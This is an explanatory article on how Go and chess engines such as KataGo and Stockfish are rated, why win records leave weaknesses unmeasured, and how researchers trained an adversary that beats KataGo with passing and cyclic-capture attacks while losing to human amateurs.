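# Superhuman Go and Chess Engines: Verified Strength, Unverified Reliability

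## How Go and chess engines work, and what strength and reliability mean

An engine is a program that plays a board game. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero play chess, KataGo plays Go, and all three are superhuman, meaning they consistently beat the best human players in ordinary play. In both games, people judged engines superhuman by counting their wins. Chess engines reached that level first, around the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Go engines followed about two decades later, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

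Such a count can miss serious weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo in almost every game, by drawing it into positions that it badly misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and analysing with KataGo since 2019, and that to their knowledge nobody had exploited the weakness before. In a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) treat Go as a good place to start on the wider problem of building AI systems that perform well in the worst case as well as on average. Understanding this work requires a little knowledge of Go and of how engines work.

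### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines (diagonals don't count) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. If a move leaves stones of both colours without liberties, the opponent's stones come off first, so a player can safely play on a surrounded point if doing so captures something.

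That last detail is why eyes matter. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent can capture a group with a single eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing into the eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played in either one alone would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board.

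Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Scoring differs between rule sets. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified form of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are set out on John Tromp's page *The game of Go*. Under these rules, a player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only her stones border (area scoring). White also gets a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. In these matches it was 6.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. In a computer match, the program scores the board automatically after removing only stones inside provably safe enemy territory.

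The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. Without it, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

Most groups spread and branch like a tree. A cyclic group instead loops round and connects to itself, closing a ring around other stones. Here is a simplified one, with X for Black, O for White and *a* for an empty point:

```
. . O O O O O . .
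. O X X X X X O .
. O X O a O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. . O O O O O . .
```

Black's sixteen stones form the ring. White has filled every liberty outside it, so the ring's only remaining liberty is *a*. White can capture the entire ring by playing there. If Black plays there first, Black captures the eight white stones inside, and the ring then has plenty of room for two eyes. In a real game the ring is less regular and the danger builds over a hundred moves or more, but the outcome still depends on who runs out of liberties first. Such rings are very rare in normal play. In the cyclic attack on KataGo, the attacker gets the engine to build one and then captures it.

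### How an engine chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. At its centre is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, which takes a board position s and outputs a pair:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The policy p gives a probability to each possible move. The value v is a single number that estimates how the game will end. A program such as KataGo can simply play the move with the highest probability, but it normally uses both of the network's outputs to guide a search.

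The method is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of future positions, one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every position x the move to the next position c that maximises

Q(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

where N counts the positions already in the tree at and below a given point, Q(c) is the average of the network's value estimates over the positions at and below c, and α is a constant. (At the opponent's turns the walk picks the move that looks worst for the engine.) The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. When the walk steps off the edge of the tree, the network evaluates the new position, and that estimate feeds into all the averages above it. After a set number of rounds, the engine plays the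 move with the most search behind it. The number of positions examined per move is the number of visits, the usual measure of how hard an engine is thinking. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training.

The search depends heavily on the policy, as a small calculation shows. Suppose α is 1 and the tree holds 101 positions, so that the square root is 10. A favourite move with policy 0.6 and 60 positions behind it gets a bonus of 0.6 × 10 / 61, or about 0.098. A move that the policy rates at 0.01, and that the search has never tried, gets 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.1. So if the two moves look equally good, the search first tries the low-rated one only after about a hundred visits to other moves, and far later if the favourite looks much better. This selectivity makes the search efficient, but where policy and value are both wrong, the search can take a great many visits to correct them.

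Stockfish instead uses minimax search, which values each move by assuming that both sides play their best moves from then on. The search continues to some depth, where an evaluation function scores the position. Alpha-beta pruning saves work by skipping lines that cannot affect the result. For example, if one move guarantees equality, and the first reply examined against a second move wins a rook for the opponent, the engine can drop the second move without checking the other replies. In the 2017 comparison by Silver and colleagues, Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero examined 80,000.

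At that time Stockfish scored positions with hand-designed features, such as material and king safety. Since then the two designs have moved closer together. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network in 2020 that could run on ordinary processors, and Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish still uses its own search, but its developers trained the network in Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

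Silver and colleagues suggest that minimax carries the network's largest error in a line up to the root of the tree, while AlphaZero's averaging tends to cancel errors out. That seems right when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. But if it misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction, averaging over more of them gives the same wrong answer.

### How an engine learns by self-play

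Nobody gives AlphaZero human games to study. Its parameters start out random and it plays against itself, using the search to pick the moves for both sides. Each finished game has a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second, a sum over moves a, pulls the policy towards π, the distribution of visits that the search produced. The last term keeps the parameters small. Because the search looks further ahead than the raw network, imitating it improves the policy, which in turn improves the search. For Go, this loop ran for 34 hours and 21 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

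*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo reduced the computation needed for self-play training fifty-fold over comparable methods. KataGo overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier engine of the same type, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Some of the gain comes from extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game.

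In this scheme, the engine trains on positions from its own games. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that it occasionally tries unlikely moves, but its games still mostly follow moves that the current network rates highly. If a type of position almost never arises in these games, a badly wrong value for it adds almost nothing to the training error, so training does little to correct it.

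### Strength, reliability and exploitability

A player's strength is its expected score against some distribution of opponents. Write v(A, o) for the average result of player A against opponent o, and D for the distribution:

strength of A = average of v(A, o), with o drawn from D

Match results depend on the choice of D. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that these results give only a relative ranking, and that the order can change with the population of players. Suppose an engine beats 9,999 opponents out of 10,000 every time and loses every game to the last one. Its win rate against a randomly chosen opponent is 99.99%, or 100% if the last opponent is left out.

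Reliability concerns the worst case. An engine is more reliable the lower the upper limit we can establish on how often it fails badly, across every position it can reach, including those an opponent steers it into. The engine above always loses to one opponent, so the upper limit on its rate of lost games is 100%, however rarely it meets that opponent.

Perfect reliability is unrealistic in a game as large as Go, because no one can compute optimal play and every engine must have weak spots. Tseng and colleagues, who call reliability "robustness", therefore set testable targets. The engine should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computing power. A third, more speculative target is that extra search should let the engine overcome its weaknesses efficiently.

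Game theory has an exact measure of the worst case. Let V be the value of the game, the average result a player gets when both sides play perfectly, and let b(A) be the best response to A, the opponent that holds A to the lowest possible score. Then

exploitability of A = V − v(A, b(A))

Rock-paper-scissors shows that a player can do well on average and still be highly exploitable. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, then V is 0. In a population where 80% of opponents always choose Scissors, 10% Rock and 10% Paper, a player who always chooses Rock averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per game. But an opponent who always chooses Paper wins every game against this player, whose exploitability is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible. A player who chooses at random with equal chances has an exploitability of 0, but also averages exactly 0 against every opponent, which is a much worse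 record in this population.

Nobody knows V for Go, but the formula can still be used if the engine plays both colours equally often. With no ties, perfect play wins with one colour and loses with the other, so if a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the value averaged over both colours is 0.5. If an opponent plays half its games with each colour and wins 90% overall, the engine scores 0.1, and its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, out of a possible 0.5. Another opponent might do better, but finding the best response would mean searching a game with roughly 10^170 decision points. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, while a failed search for attacks gives no upper bound.

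Exploitability can also give a strong engine and a weak one the same score. If an engine always answers in the same way, an opponent with a single winning line can repeat it to win every game. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one such weakness is therefore exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to find, for example by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

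### Why researchers expected self-play to remove weaknesses

There were decent reasons to think that an engine trained like KataGo would have no easy exploits. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the engine and benefits from its every mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-play tends to uncover exploits that are easy to discover, and that training then removes them. Go should also help, and Tseng and colleagues list its advantages: an attacker can only make legal moves, the engines are far above human level, and, because the game is adversarial, an engine loses nothing in ordinary play by becoming harder to exploit.

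Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited. The classic version is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player records all the opponent's moves and plays the best response to the whole record. In rock-paper-scissors, if the record contains only Rock, the best response is Paper. Once the record holds more than twice as much Paper as Rock, Scissors becomes the best response, and later Rock does. The swings shrink relative to the growing record, and the proportions of the three moves approach a third each.

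The averaging is essential. A player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice cycles forever from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, and is exploitable at every step. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. AlphaZero's training is closer to responding only to the latest choice than to Brown's procedure, since it generates games with the latest version of a single network. It also never computes a best response, but adjusts the parameters towards somewhat better play on the positions it has seen. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of training, so whether practical self-play gets close to the ideal is an empirical question.

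Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, yet most amateurs beat that opponent. This cycle does not fit the pattern that *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed for games people enjoy. In that pattern, cycles are common among players of middling skill, where one style counters another, and they shrink quickly towards the strongest strategies. If Go has this shape, a player that beats KataGo should nearly always be very good in general, and a long record of wins against strong opponents would be decent evidence of how a player would do against everyone else, so the difference between strength and reliability might not matter much at the top.

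Before 2022, KataGo had an outstanding record and a training method descended from one with a convergence theorem, and strong players had used it for three years without reporting such failures. This evidence did not establish a limit on how badly KataGo could fail in ways nobody had looked for.

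## Confirming that an engine is stronger than any human

To show that an engine is stronger than any human, testers fix its version, hardware and thinking time, choose opponents that include the best humans available, split the colours evenly and count the results. They then estimate how large the advantage is and how much of it could be luck. Top professionals rarely play more than a few games against a program, so most of the evidence is indirect. The engine beats other engines, some of which have beaten professionals. Rating systems put these chains of results on a single scale.

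### The Elo formula

Chess players mostly use the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has one number, and only the differences matter. If A's rating is d points above B's, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 400-point lead this is 1 / (1 + 0.1), so A should score about 91%. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 800 predicts 99%. After each game the ratings move:

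new rating = old rating + K · (S − E)

Here S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K = 10, a player rated 400 points above an opponent gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat.

The formula also predicts the results of matches that never took place. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and odds multiply along a chain. If A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, A should beat C by a hundred to one, even if the two have never met. This is useful when C is a human champion who won't play a hundred games against A. But it assumes that one number is enough to describe each player's strength. If one player always chose Rock, another Paper and a third Scissors, all three would settle at the same rating, and Elo would predict 50% in pairings where one side wins every time.

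### How many games it takes

A win rate p measured over n games has a margin of error. The usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

and intervals built this way contain the true win rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. An engine that wins 60 games out of 100 has an interval of roughly 50% to 70%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of anywhere between 3 and 144 points. With 600 wins out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 57% and 63%, or about 49 to 93 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many games. (For very short matches, or scores close to 0% or 100%, the approximation is poor and an exact binomial calculation is better.)

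The interval also assumes that the tester chose n in advance. A tester who checks the score after every game and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50% will declare a winner far too often, because in a long series between equal players, the interval nearly always excludes 50% at some point.

Stockfish's developers need to check the score as they go, since a typical improvement to their engine is worth only an Elo point or two and testing it takes an enormous number of games. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth nothing (H0) and that it is worth 2 Elo points (H1). Volunteers' computers play the changed version against the unchanged one, and each result adds

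ln [ P(result if H1 is true) / P(result if H0 is true) ]

to a running total. If the total rises above ln(0.95/0.05), which is about 2.94, the developers accept the change. If it falls below −2.94 they reject it. These limits keep both kinds of mistake, accepting a useless change and rejecting a good one, at about 5%.

To simplify, suppose there are no draws, H0 is a 50% win rate, and H1 is a 55% win rate, a lead of 35 points. Each win adds ln(0.55/0.5) = 0.095 to the total and each loss subtracts 0.105. If the true rate is 55%, the total climbs by 0.005 per game on average, and the test takes about 530 games.

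A 2-point difference takes far more games to confirm because the expected score is only 50.29%. If 60% of games are draws, the test needs about 64,000 games on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly right, and about 105,000 when the true difference is halfway between them. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would always need about 130,000. The test rejects bad changes sooner, after about 12,000 games for one that makes the engine 5 points weaker. Changes that pass in fast games then go through a second test with more thinking time.

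Chess programmers can measure very small gains in strength, but they do so by playing the engine against a near-copy of itself. A gain of 2 points against the previous version needn't be as large against other opponents.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

The best-known evidence in Go comes from far fewer games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol 4–1. The result is weak statistical evidence, although Aju News later called it overwhelming. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 28% to over 99%. The case became convincing because AlphaGo kept winning, including a 3–0 victory by a newer version over Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, in 2017.

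Lee's single win came after three defeats. Fortune (2016) reported that Lee thought the program was not perfect, and that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis expected the loss to help his team identify weaknesses. The loss lowered AlphaGo's win rate in the match by 20 percentage points, but it may be the most informative of the five games about reliability, because it contains a position that the engine handled badly.

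KataGo's strength relative to humans can be inferred from comparisons with other engines. Wang and colleagues point out that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. If the two sides were equally strong, this would happen about once in a million attempts. The 95% lower bound on ELF's win rate is 86%, which corresponds to a lead of about 317 Elo points over those professionals. KataGo then overtook ELF, and its later networks have had about 30 times as much training as the version that did so. Once one engine has been compared with human players, matches between engines at different numbers of visits can be used to estimate how the others compare.

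On this basis, Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of their time was already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, and far surpassed them at ten million. They are less clear about the network's strength without search, describing it in one place as competitive with top professionals and in another as comparable to a top-100 European player, which is a good deal weaker. They also judge that the copy of AlphaZero that Timbers and colleagues attacked played at least at the level of a top-200 professional with 800 visits, and may have been superhuman. KataGo therefore becomes superhuman somewhere below 4,096 visits, but these estimates don't narrow the range much further. This matters because an attack that works only against an engine with little or no search might just be beating a player of human strength.

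### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

By 2026, Go professionals had long stopped expecting to beat the best engines without a handicap. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, who leads the world rankings, lost to the Korean engine HanDol in January 2019, at 18, and told Aju News afterwards that his generation would find it difficult to win however hard they worked. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, taking Black and starting with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move.

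The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. A modern graphics card can get through thousands of visits in 20 seconds, so the limit was less restrictive than it sounds.

이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves. According to 강 (2026) in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, an unexpected move early in the game had caught him out.

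For the second game, two days later, Shin had a plan. He opened with a very long corner sequence known as the flying dagger, which uses up a large part of the board early on and so leaves less room for the engine to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin admitted afterwards that he had at one point thought he was losing. But he played the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes. (Press reports disagree on whether the game lasted 290 moves or 299.)

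In the deciding game on 21 July, KataGo opened differently, and Shin again avoided fighting and focused on secure territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese account based on Yonhap news agency reports, describes one main attack, beginning at move 80, that gave Shin a large area from the top of the board to the centre. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves and took the series 2–1.

None of these accounts describes Shin luring the engine into the kind of position that the cyclic attack exploits. He seems to have won by playing good Go in a style that suited a player with a head start. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, which is wrong because people using the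 cyclic attack had done so years earlier.

When one side nearly always wins, a handicap match measures the gap between two players better than an even match does. The information a single game gives about the rating gap is proportional to E(1 − E), where E is one side's expected score. This is 0.25 when the chances are equal and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time, so a balanced game gives roughly 25 times as much information. A handicap brings the chances closer to equal and expresses the gap in stones or points.

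Many people expected the gap in strength to be larger. Yonhap reported that people in the Go world generally expected Shin to lose the series and thought he would do well to win one game, and that KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals at two stones. Engines had also had ten years to improve since AlphaGo. It was therefore surprising that a two-stone handicap was enough for even one human.

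Part of the explanation may be that a small difference in points can produce a huge difference in Elo. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo gains 15 points on Shin in an average game, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Shin wins an even game only when KataGo does at least 2.5 standard deviations worse than its average, about 0.6% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of nearly 900 Elo points. A two-stone handicap is worth about 17 points, so with it Shin wins whenever KataGo gains less than 17, about 63% of the time. As both players approach perfect play, fewer points are left to gain, but the stronger player can still win almost every even game.

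The actual margins fit this picture fairly well. KataGo made up around 12 or 13 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third, though these figures don't measure the gap directly, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety. KataGo's search also assumes that the opponent reads positions as it does, so it doesn't specifically favor moves that a human would find hard to answer. A player who starts behind needs the opponent to make mistakes, so an engine designed for handicap games might have done better.

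Three games are also too few to estimate Shin's true win rate at this handicap precisely, since a 2–1 result is consistent with anything from 9% to 99%. The result is good evidence that the best human can sometimes beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, and it gives no reason to doubt that KataGo would easily win an even match.

### The Generals.io agent

An agent's win rate can be estimated more precisely when it has played many games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move armies around a grid that they can only partly see. After seven days of self-play training on four graphics processors, they entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months without changing its parameters. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and the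 interval formula above gives the same margin of 2.2 points that they report.

The agent came first in all ten weekly standings, but the paper describes these as one continuous record rather than ten independent tests. It also reports ratings recalculated for every player from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. With K = 10, the agent led the next player by 154 Elo points, and the chance that another player deserved an equal rating was 0.3%. With K = 40, the lead was almost the same, at 156 points, but the chance rose to 25%, because ratings then reflect only about the last ten games and are much noisier.

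Straka and colleagues also broke the results down by opponent, because an agent can climb a ladder by beating weak players. Mithraaaa and shimatetsu shared the highest rating that any human reached in the period, and the game's community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever.

| Opponents | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 1,069 | 877 | 82.0% | 79% |
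| Humans rated 100 or higher | 158 | 110 | 69.6% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 64.0% | 51% |

The result against Mithraaaa is very solid. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, since an equal player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The count for these two opponents also includes 15 games played after the two months ended, and the choice of when to stop counting matters for a result so close to the usual 5% threshold.

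Straka and colleagues explicitly define "superhuman" by these records. That definition is reasonable, but it allows for many losses, since humans beat the agent in 18% of their games. The records include no opponent trained specifically to beat it. Mithraaaa, a very good player, had plenty of opportunity to look for a weakness in 256 games, which is some evidence that none was easy to find, although a person trying to win ranked games is not searching systematically.

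### What a record of wins leaves out

Imagine an engine with a much better record than that, with no losses at all in 1,000 games. If its true loss rate is q, the chance of getting through n games without a loss is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound is about 0.3% for 1,000 games and three in a million for a million games.

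This bound applies only to opponents drawn from the same pool as those the engine has faced. Suppose again that an engine beats 9,999 out of 10,000 opponents and always loses to the other one. In a thousand games against randomly chosen opponents, it has a 90% chance of never meeting that one, and a tester would need about 30,000 games for a 95% chance of including it. If that opponent isn't in the pool because nobody has yet thought of playing that way, no number of these games will reveal the weakness.

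Testers can tolerate this if strong players rarely have such opponents, as Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture suggested. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The idea is that there are many ways to be mediocre, but only a few ways to play almost perfectly or as badly as possible.

To measure the width, Czarnecki and colleagues took a set of strategies and the table of results between them, and computed a Nash equilibrium for the game of choosing one strategy from the set. The strategies used in the equilibrium formed the first group. They removed these and repeated the calculation until no strategies were left. Rock, Paper and Scissors form one group, whereas players whose results follow a strict ranking get a group each, so large groups are a sign of cycles. They proved that an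 earlier group never does worse than a later one when each side mixes its strategies optimally. In nine real games, they found the expected shape, with large groups at middling skill and small ones near the top.

If that holds for Go, a single rating describes a very strong engine well, and multiplying odds along a chain of opponents, as Elo does, gives roughly the right odds.

The main weakness of this measurement is that it relies on a sample of strategies, since nobody can list every way of playing Go. The usual sampling methods produce players that try to play well in general, so they would probably miss a specialist that beats one top engine and loses to almost everyone else. In a normal rating pool, such a specialist would get a very low rating. If it were rated 2,000 points below KataGo, the Elo formula would predict one win in 100,000 games between them. Yet the opponent that Wang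 and colleagues trained won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

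## Training an opponent to find an engine's weaknesses

Wang and colleagues trained that opponent, the adversary, with a modified version of KataGo's training method. The adversary learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, the victim, rather than from games against itself.

### The attacker's access and the test of success

The adversary can run the victim's network on any position and see the policy and value it outputs, but it cannot see the network's parameters. Researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of an engine has it. The victim's parameters are frozen, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

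A high win rate alone would not show that the victim has a specific weakness, because an attacker could train a copy of KataGo for longer, or let it search more deeply, and win by playing better Go. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much computing power the adversary needed in training and during games. Even a small amount isn't proof, since a more efficient training method might produce a stronger engine with little computing power. The deciding evidence is that the adversary beats the victim but loses to ordinary players whom the victim beats, a non-transitive result that greater skill at Go cannot explain.

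### How the adversary learns

In self-play, an engine trains on the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only on positions from its own turns, because they wanted it to exploit the victim and not imitate it.

The adversary also uses a different search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent looks for good replies. If a move sets a trap that wins when the victim ignores it and loses when the victim defends, an ordinary search devotes more and more of its visits to the defence and ends up valuing the trap at close to zero. But if the victim's policy gives the defence a probability of only 5%, the trap works 95% of the time against that victim. The adversary's search therefore samples the victim's replies from the victim's policy, while choosing the adversary's own moves by the usual formula. The averages it uses to value moves include only finished games and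 positions where the adversary is to move.

This model is exact for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of its turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move would take roughly 2.5 million network evaluations. Wang and colleagues trained with the simpler model.

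The adversary's network started from random parameters. Gray-box access rules out copying the victim's parameters, and a random start also makes training more likely to find odd strategies instead of producing a slightly better KataGo. The network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim's, and took about a fiftieth as much computation to run.

A random player loses every game against KataGo, and identical results give no information about which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets help because who owns each point at the end still varies between lost games. The other remedy is a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing difficulty. KataGo's developers publish its earlier versions, known as checkpoints. The adversary began against a weaker checkpoint and moved on to the next when it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest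 network playing without search, the curriculum could continue by giving that network more visits.

### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against victims without search, over six checkpoints. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network. Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train that network.

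The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo has surrounded nearly everything. A human would say the scattered stones are dead and KataGo is winning easily. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. But KataGo hasn't yet played the moves that would make its territory provably safe, so the scoring program leaves the scattered stones on the board, and the empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player. The adversary's corner has no enemy stones in it, so it counts in full and the adversary wins.

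KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller neural network predicted the adversary's win rate almost exactly, so a network can evaluate these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo fails because nothing similar came up in its self-play games.

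A little search makes the attack much less effective. When the victim used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, though it was 88% if the adversary used the accurate model of the victim. At 16 visits, the adversary won 8% of games even with the accurate model, and at 32 visits or more the attack no longer worked.

Wang and colleagues also tried simple programs that don't learn. One plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. It won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network, which played without search, mostly because of komi. The strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, also playing without search, lost every game to this program and to another that plays entirely at random. So finding some version of the flaw didn't require a trained adversary, although the trained one won with both colours and often by more than 50 points.

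### The dispute over scoring, and a patch

Wang and colleagues first published the passing attack alone, in November 2022. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected that people normally apply Tromp-Taylor scoring only after capturing all the dead stones, and that the adversary loses to KataGo when the game is scored realistically.

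Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules they had set it to play by. Its network receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set. KataGo's optional features for more human-like play, including one that encourages it to pass when a game looks finished, were off.

That is a good answer to the charge that the match was unfair, since KataGo had the information it needed and still lost from winning positions. But the critics were right to question what the result meant. A human looking at the final boards would see that KataGo understood which stones were dead, so the attack is weak evidence that it misjudges the fighting in Go. A search of 32 visits is also enough to stop the attack.

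To get past this flaw, Wang and colleagues patched the victim's code. The patched engine can pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own provably safe territory. It also can't play inside that territory, so that it doesn't fill in its own liberties while waiting for the game to end. The patch makes it slightly weaker, by about 30 Elo points. Against the unpatched version, it won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each. It won all 1,600 evaluation games against the passing adversary, which confirms that the early pass had caused the losses. The researchers then attacked the patched engine in the same way.

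### The cyclic attack

The new adversary again started from random parameters, this time against a very early checkpoint. Its curriculum had 28 stages. In the first 11, it played successive KataGo networks that used no search. The rest gradually raised the strongest network's visits to 131,072.

The result was the cyclic attack, in which the adversary gives up most of the board to capture one large ring of stones. The attack doesn't depend on scoring rules, because the adversary actually captures the stones. It also works on the unpatched engine.

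| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes ten sample games against an opponent using 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Its losses are large because it has almost nothing else on the board if the capture fails.

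Training the adversary took about 2,200 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that compute went to running the victim at high visit counts in the later stages. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The Elo formula, turned around, gives the rating lead that would produce a given win rate. For 97.3% it is

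d = 400 · log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620

The adversary should therefore be 620 points stronger than a superhuman engine. If KataGo at this setting is 400 points above the best human player, the adversary should win about 36 × 10 = 360 games against that player for every one it loses. But a member of the research team who is a Go novice beat it as both Black and White. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search assumed the humans would play like KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary often does badly even against other versions of KataGo.

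The same result fits the exploitability formula much better. If the adversary played each colour equally often, KataGo scored 0.027 per game, so its exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a possible 0.5.

### How much more search helps

At ten million visits, the engine takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. The adversary's win rate was 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The overall drop is much too large to be chance, but the drop between the last two tests could easily be. Those two tests also used different numbers of parallel search threads, 10 and 1,024, and more threads tend to make an engine play worse for the same number of visits.

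The adversary's win rate can fall even if KataGo evaluates the rings no better. The adversary plans as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. It may then put off a capture because it wrongly predicts that KataGo won't defend. The adversary lost 9 of the 50 games at a million visits, and in 5 of those it blundered from a winning position. When Wang and colleagues gave it the more accurate model in these five positions, it found a correct move in all of them, in some cases by simulating only 10 of KataGo's visits. If it had gone on to win those games, it would have won 46 of the 50.

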